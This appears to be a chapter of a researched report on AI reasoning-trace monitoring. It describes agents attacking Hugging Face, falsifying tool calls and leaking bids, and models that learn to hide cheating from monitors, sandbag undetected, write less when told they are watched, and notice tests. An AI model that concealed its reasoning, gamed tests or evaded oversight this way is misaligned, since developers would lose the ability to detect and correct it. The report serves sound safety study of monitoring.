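The independent investigators could not settle the question. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and their agreement with the company did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards, its own investigation or its plans for improvement. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include checking its claims.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what Wijk and colleagues published, and it limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts from traces. Their private report to the company had contained more than 100, so many of the published quotations are paraphrases. They say that, apart from the cases they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

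Wijk and colleagues began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and later worked with about 285, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the agents' activity. Their final set covers a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. They say each addition led them to revise the report substantially, and they discovered the falsified tool calls only during their last visit.

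Wijk and colleagues had far too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Some of the attackers had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

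METR had called for wider access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says that a thorough investigation requires access to run the models involved, search their training data, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine researchers and received most of the relevant transcripts. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

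Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge a conflict of interest that is hard to avoid. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in after the next incident. They write that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Those conclusions concern what the agents did and wrote, but OpenAI's own statement is the only published support for the claim that trace monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

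## What training does to the trace

Investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face largely because the agents wrote about it so openly. The argument's sixth premise is that newly trained models will continue to write this way. Training can put optimization pressure on a trace, meaning any incentive, intended or not, that changes what the trace contains. The result researchers worry about most is obfuscation, in which a trace omits or disguises the reasoning for an act that the model still carries out.

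### How a penalty can remove the words and leave the act

Reinforcement learning makes all the text from high-scoring attempts more likely. That includes the trace and the tool calls, even if the grader, the program that scores each attempt, checks only the result.

Suppose a developer trains the printer agent on many lease negotiations and gives it one point whenever the price falls below £900. Leaking a rival bid always works, while honest bargaining works 30% of the time. The grader can't recognise a leak in an email, but it can recognise a plan to leak in a trace, so the developer takes away a point for every such plan. There are then three kinds of run:

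- Honest bargaining scores 0.3 on average.
- A leak that the agent plans in its trace scores 1 − 1 = 0.
- A leak that follows an innocent-looking trace scores 1.

Assume these make up 60%, 38% and 2% of runs at the start, and each round of training multiplies each share by one plus its score, then rescales the shares to total 100%. Real training is more complicated, but it also favours whatever scores best.

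| Rounds of training | Honest bargaining | Leak with a written plan | Leak without one | All leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 40% |
| 4 | 71% | 16% | 13% | 29% |
| 8 | 47% | 4% | 49% | 53% |
| 10 | 28% | 1% | 70% | 72% |

At first, both the written plans and the leaks become less common under the penalty. But by the tenth round, the agent leaks in 72% of runs and writes down a plan in about 1%. A developer who counted only the plans would think the problem had nearly disappeared.

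The outcome depends on the 2% of runs in which the agent leaked without planning it in writing. If the agent could not leak without a written plan, leaks would fall to about 4% by the tenth round. A penalty on traces is therefore most likely to backfire for acts that need little written reasoning, such as attaching a file. Penalising the leak itself would discourage leaks whether or not the agent wrote a plan, but the grader would first have to recognise the leak in the email.

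### Training against a monitor

In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model as it trained on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating the tests instead of writing working code. A second model, used as a monitor, detected the cheating far better when it read the traces than when it saw only the actions. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little of this training reduced the cheating, but with too much, the model learned to keep its intentions out of the trace and went on cheating.

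Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ran similar experiments on small open-weight models. They used three kinds of task, each with a way to cheat:

- In a coding task, the model saw two tests and could write code that passed only those two. A third, hidden test exposed the trick.
- In a set of hard mathematics problems, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer.
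- In a translation task, the model had to express a mathematical statement in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The checker tested only whether the result was valid Lean, so a trivial statement passed.

The monitor read the question and the trace and judged whether the model was cheating. When this judgment counted towards the reward in the coding task, the model cheated less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. It then learned to write traces that fooled the monitor and went back to cheating, much as the printer agent does in the table.

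Surprisingly, obfuscation also appeared in the mathematics and Lean tasks when the reward depended only on passing the checker. The models wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the loophole. The monitor's accuracy dropped sharply, and it dropped further when its verdict was added to the reward. This is probably because the models didn't need the trace to exploit the loophole. If any negative number earns full marks, the reward is the same whatever the model writes beforehand.

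Anwar and colleagues conclude that training against a monitor is not the only cause of obfuscation. Their experiments are weaker evidence about leading models, because the researchers trained models with about seven billion parameters, used an equally small model as the monitor, and encouraged the cheating with examples or hints. A stronger monitor might have noticed that a negative answer did not follow from the reasoning.

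### Pressure without a trace grader

Direct pressure means that the reward depends on the trace itself, as it does for the penalised printer agent. Indirect pressure changes the trace through some other part of training. Guan and colleagues expected several forms of indirect pressure, including length penalties, to reduce monitorability over time.

A length penalty rewards the model for dropping any sentence that doesn't help it finish the task. The freight company's agent may need to note that Hale cancels on Friday, but it doesn't need to write "That would be blackmail" to send the threat. Training for brevity could remove that sentence first, even though the training didn't penalize its content.

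Grading outputs can also affect traces, because the same model writes both. If a developer trains the printer agent never to mention confidential bids in its emails, the agent may stop mentioning them in its reasoning too. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* offers a guess about why Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. The models may not distinguish strongly between the space for thinking and the space for answers, so training on answers would shape both.

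Developers also train new models on text written by older ones. A new model could learn from that text to leave things out of its trace, even if developers never trained its traces directly. Public writing about trace monitoring could also lead to omissions, since a model trained on it may recognise signs that someone reads its reasoning. This is still a hypothesis, which researchers could test by training otherwise similar models with and without such text.

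Finally, developers choose which models to release and which training methods to keep. If they reject every version whose traces describe cheating, they may end up with a model that cheats without describing it. This can happen even if no grader sees the traces, because the developers use them to choose.

### When developers graded traces by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that traces reached the graders by mistake. According to Redwood Research, a technical error exposed traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of its training. Anthropic also exposed the traces of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so.

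Anthropic does not believe that the errors in Mythos Preview's development pose significant safety risks at that model's level of capability, but it concedes that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools showed that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing this in its scratchpad. Showing that the exposure in 8% of episodes caused this would require a version of the model trained without the error. Redwood Research thinks the accidents were not the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning.

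OpenAI built a system to detect trace grading automatically and used it to search its past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the results. Some graders had been able to read the traces of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader scored 1.5% of runs. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects, mainly because access to the traces had made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores and the models' monitorability had stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same monitorability score.

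Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the error had raised. The evidence can't rule out a narrow effect, though, and the review gives a hypothetical example. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marks down only those:

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of all runs, or 15 in a million

The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish without otherwise changing its traces, and the monitorability tests would not detect the loss. Such a small share can still matter because leading models train on so many runs, though OpenAI does not publish the number of runs. Redwood Research estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the accident suppressed concerning statements of this kind. Even then, it expects that the model's traces would probably still reveal a damaging action. Developers would lose evidence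 about what the model wants that they would want before releasing it.

OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood still thought the published evidence wouldn't convince anyone who assumes that OpenAI reports selectively. In its earlier article on Anthropic, Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces out of training. Outsiders evidently can't tell from a model's behaviour whether a grader had access to its traces.

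### Evidence that traces can survive training

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues studied leading models and found that reinforcement learning does not always make traces less useful. Those models had been rewarded for finishing tasks, so the result is somewhat reassuring about ordinary training, but it doesn't cover training that penalises what a trace contains.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) reports another encouraging result, this time on controllability, a model's ability to change its trace on request. The researchers took more than 13,000 tasks from existing collections and added an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. They measured controllability as the share of traces that complied. Low controllability is encouraging because a model that can't follow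 such instructions in its reasoning probably can't keep a plan out of it either.

The 13 models tested followed the instruction in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Models often noticed in their traces that they were breaking it, then kept doing so. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning. One small model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, lost more than 90% of its control during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their control only slightly.

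OpenAI acknowledged that following instructions about letters is a stand-in for what a hostile model would do, and that nobody understood why control was so low or whether it would stay low. It described the test as an early warning and promised to publish the results for future leading models. Six months later, the test showed that control had risen.

### Training for informative traces

If training can make traces less informative, it may also be able to make them more so. Anwar and colleagues start from mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They prove an upper limit on how much a trace can help an ideal monitor:

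gain in accuracy from reading the trace ≤ √(2 × *I*)

Here *I* is the mutual information, given the prompt, between the trace and the property the monitor looks for. If *I* is zero, the trace doesn't help even an ideal monitor. A practical monitor can fail even when *I* is high, either because it misunderstands how the trace leads to the act or because it misjudges the act.

A developer can't reward *I* directly without labels showing which runs were harmful. Anwar and colleagues therefore reward the connection between a trace and whatever the model does next. The model writes a group of traces for the same prompt, and each run earns a bonus based on this score:

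score = log(probability of the output after its own trace ÷ average probability of that output after every trace in the group)

Suppose the printer agent writes four traces, and only one of them plans to attach the rival bid. The probability of the leaking email is 0.8 after that trace and 0.2 after each of the others, so the average is 0.35. The leaking run scores log(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the leak were equally likely after all four traces, the score would be log 1, or zero. The bonus therefore favours traces that make the next act predictable.

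The researchers added this bonus while also training against the monitor, the condition that had produced the most obfuscation. The model gradually stopped cheating in the coding task, never started in the mathematics task, and cheated less but did not stop in the Lean task. A separate model rated how completely the traces accounted for the answers, on a scale from 0 to 4. The rating rose from 1.7 to 2.6 for coding and from 1.0 to 2.5 for Lean, but hardly changed for mathematics.

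The bonus can reward a trace that predicts an output without revealing the harmful part. The printer agent's trace might predict the wording of its email perfectly but never mention the attachment. A model could also raise its score by copying its answer into the trace.

To test for copying, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with the bonus and told it what the evaluator rewarded. Under one version of the prompt, the share of traces that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. A judge found deliberate attempts to exploit the grader in only about 1% of cases. The authors do not consider the effect on the average score meaningful, although the score was about a quarter higher under that version of the prompt. They accept that a model could still, in theory, game the grader or use a private code that only it can read.

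### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a drop in monitorability. Even in ordinary tests, which didn't ask the model to hide anything, a monitor that read only Astra's traces did worse than one that read GPT-5.6 Sol's. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower on almost every test. OpenAI attributed most of the gap to Astra's shorter traces, more of which were empty or nearly empty.

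Much of the gap closed when the two models wrote traces of the same length, but some remained. On the medical test, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's diagnoses, yet the reasons in its traces often seemed unrelated to the patient. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a cheat as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more openly described getting round a restriction. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a euphemism is harder for a monitor to catch whether or not it is deliberate.

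Monitors that saw only the actions did better with Astra than with Sol. On two tests, this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. The gain is less reassuring on a test that involved smuggling out confidential figures, where it came from Astra hiding the figures more clumsily than Sol did. Monitors that read everything, as OpenAI's live system does, generally did worse with Astra.

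Astra can also control its traces far better than Sol or the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Control depends heavily on trace length, so OpenAI compared traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Astra followed instructions about its trace in 60.9% of them, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, the prompt contained a history question and an instruction to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. AISI used its own test and measured control at 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

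The next tests came closer to real concealment. OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, and in some runs also told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. A monitor that read only the traces caught every successful attack when Astra had not been warned. When Astra had been warned, it wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer, although nobody had asked Astra to hide. A monitor that read both traces and actions still caught every attack. Astra could also underperform on purpose without alerting a specialised monitor, but only when OpenAI explicitly told it to avoid detection.

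OpenAI asked Astra to solve hard mathematics problems secretly while it did a programming job, and chose problems that Astra could solve only by reasoning in writing. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with full access always detected the secret work. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion is largely confined to misconduct that requires no written reasoning.

The range of harmful actions that models can take without written reasoning is growing. AISI estimated the difficulty of competition problems each model could solve 50% of the time without writing anything first, measured by how long the problems take a person. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra may have seen similar problems in training, which would inflate its figure. But leaking information takes less than half an hour of reasoning, and Astra might now be able to work out even a fairly elaborate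 fraud without writing anything down.

In another test, OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable on the coding tasks, and the monitor caught less of its cheating. Asking it to be more monitorable did not improve the result. A model that wanted to mislead its developer about how well monitoring works might therefore be able to do so by hiding more in deployment than it did during the tests.

### Recurrent depth

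Part of the argument over Astra concerns its design. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, in part of the model. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once. A looped transformer passes the token through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. Each extra pass can do some reasoning, but it produces only numbers, not readable text.

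Recurrent depth is attractive because it can save computing power. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less. Unlike the pressures described above, recurrent depth doesn't push the model to hide anything. But it lets the model do more before it has to write, which weakens the need to reason in writing, and Korbak and colleagues rely on that need.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited the technique so that the model's reasoning stayed readable. Pachocki agreed that trace monitoring could become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the move "potentially reckless".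 Several other experts worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the method and taking it further.

OpenAI has incomplete evidence on why Astra has greater control over its traces. It is "quite confident" that changes in architecture are not the reason, and "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading took place. It found that control increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, the reverse of what it had reported for the small OLMo model in March. Greater control also correlated with a greater ability to work without a trace, but the correlation doesn't establish the cause. OpenAI's statement about architecture covers only control, so it is still unclear how much recurrent depth added to what Astra can do without a trace.

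### Better behaviour and less evidence of it

OpenAI released Astra despite the decline, partly because the model behaved better than its predecessor in tests:

| Share of runs in which the model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| followed improper instructions from a message board | 52% | 0% |
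| caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

These tests measure what the models did, so Astra's shorter traces can't directly explain the improvement. The office figures are for models that weren't given the instructions about asking permission that users' agents normally receive. With those instructions, the rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

External testers were more cautious. Astra often wrote that it might be in a test, so Apollo Research did not regard its low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered in its trace whether the setting was simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this influenced its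 actions.

OpenAI regards a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend, as the main protection against harm, and monitoring as an additional layer. But undetected misconduct can rise even when total misconduct falls. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of an older model's 100 harmful acts and 30% of a newer model's 50. The number of undetected acts then rises from 10 to 15. OpenAI has not published the rates in real use that would show whether undetected misconduct rose or fell with Astra.

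Some of the strongest warnings came from within OpenAI. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, who works on monitoring at the company, as saying that trace monitoring "has no good substitute now". Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) similarly concludes that developers need ways to check a model's alignment that don't depend on reading its trace. The company is working on monitors that read a model's internal activity instead.

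### Insiders who learn what is watched

Human insiders also adapt to monitoring, like the bank insider who timed his offences to fall between audits. Astra wrote shorter traces under observation, which looks similar because OpenAI had told the model about the check.

But a model can adapt without any such knowledge. The printer agent in the first table never infers that a grader marks down written plans. Runs without plans score better, so training makes them more common. A habit acquired in training also goes into every copy of the model, whereas a bank fraudster mostly keeps what he knows to himself.

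The remedies also differ. A bank can audit on random dates, but replacing the monitor won't help a developer recover a plan the model never wrote down. The developer can instead give the same model the same task with and without a mention of monitoring and compare the traces. OpenAI ran such a test and found a change in Astra that observers of a human suspect could only have guessed at.

### Keeping traces away from graders

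The simplest safeguard against direct pressure is to hide traces from the grader that assigns the reward. It receives the tool calls, their results and the final answer, while a separate monitor reads the trace and alerts people without affecting the score. OpenAI has committed not to apply optimization pressure directly to the traces of its leading reasoning models.

The accidents show that a commitment needs checking. Redwood Research suggests altering only the trace in a sample of runs and testing whether the reward changes. It also suggests reading the exact input to the grader in 100 random cases. If 8% of runs contain the fault, this second check has about a one in 4,000 chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of missing it. If fewer than 0.01% do, it will miss the fault at least 99% of the time. Redwood Research guesses that one person could set up a reasonably reliable process in a couple of weeks.

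The larger drawback is that developers lose a useful training signal. When a monitor finds in the trace that the printer agent means to leak a bid, the quickest response is to lower the run's reward. A developer that follows the policy has to fix the task instead, for example by teaching the grader to recognise a confidential attachment. This is slower, and for some misconduct it may be impossible, since a deliberately wrong answer and an honest mistake can look identical without the trace. In those cases the developer can see from the trace that something is wrong but can't use it to set the reward.

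The policy also does not address several causes of decline. Rewards for brevity can still shorten traces, training on outputs can indirectly change them, and new models can pick up the habits of old ones. The small models that Anwar and colleagues trained on mathematics and Lean learned to write misleading traces even though no grader had read the traces. The policy also does not stop a more capable model from needing less written reasoning, or a developer from choosing an architecture that allows it. If OpenAI is right about Astra, the sharpest known decline happened without significant direct grading of traces.

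A strict ban on rewards that depend on the trace would also rule out one possible remedy, the bonus for informative traces. OpenAI says it is investigating training methods that encourage monitorability without encouraging obfuscation. Such a method would have to reward a trace for predicting what the agent does next, even when that action is harmful, and never for sounding harmless. The developer would need to check whether it worked using tests and monitors that were not part of the training.

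OpenAI also says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not published the limit. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at the company, has called for developers to agree on limits, because a developer that protects its traces may lose ground to rivals that don't.
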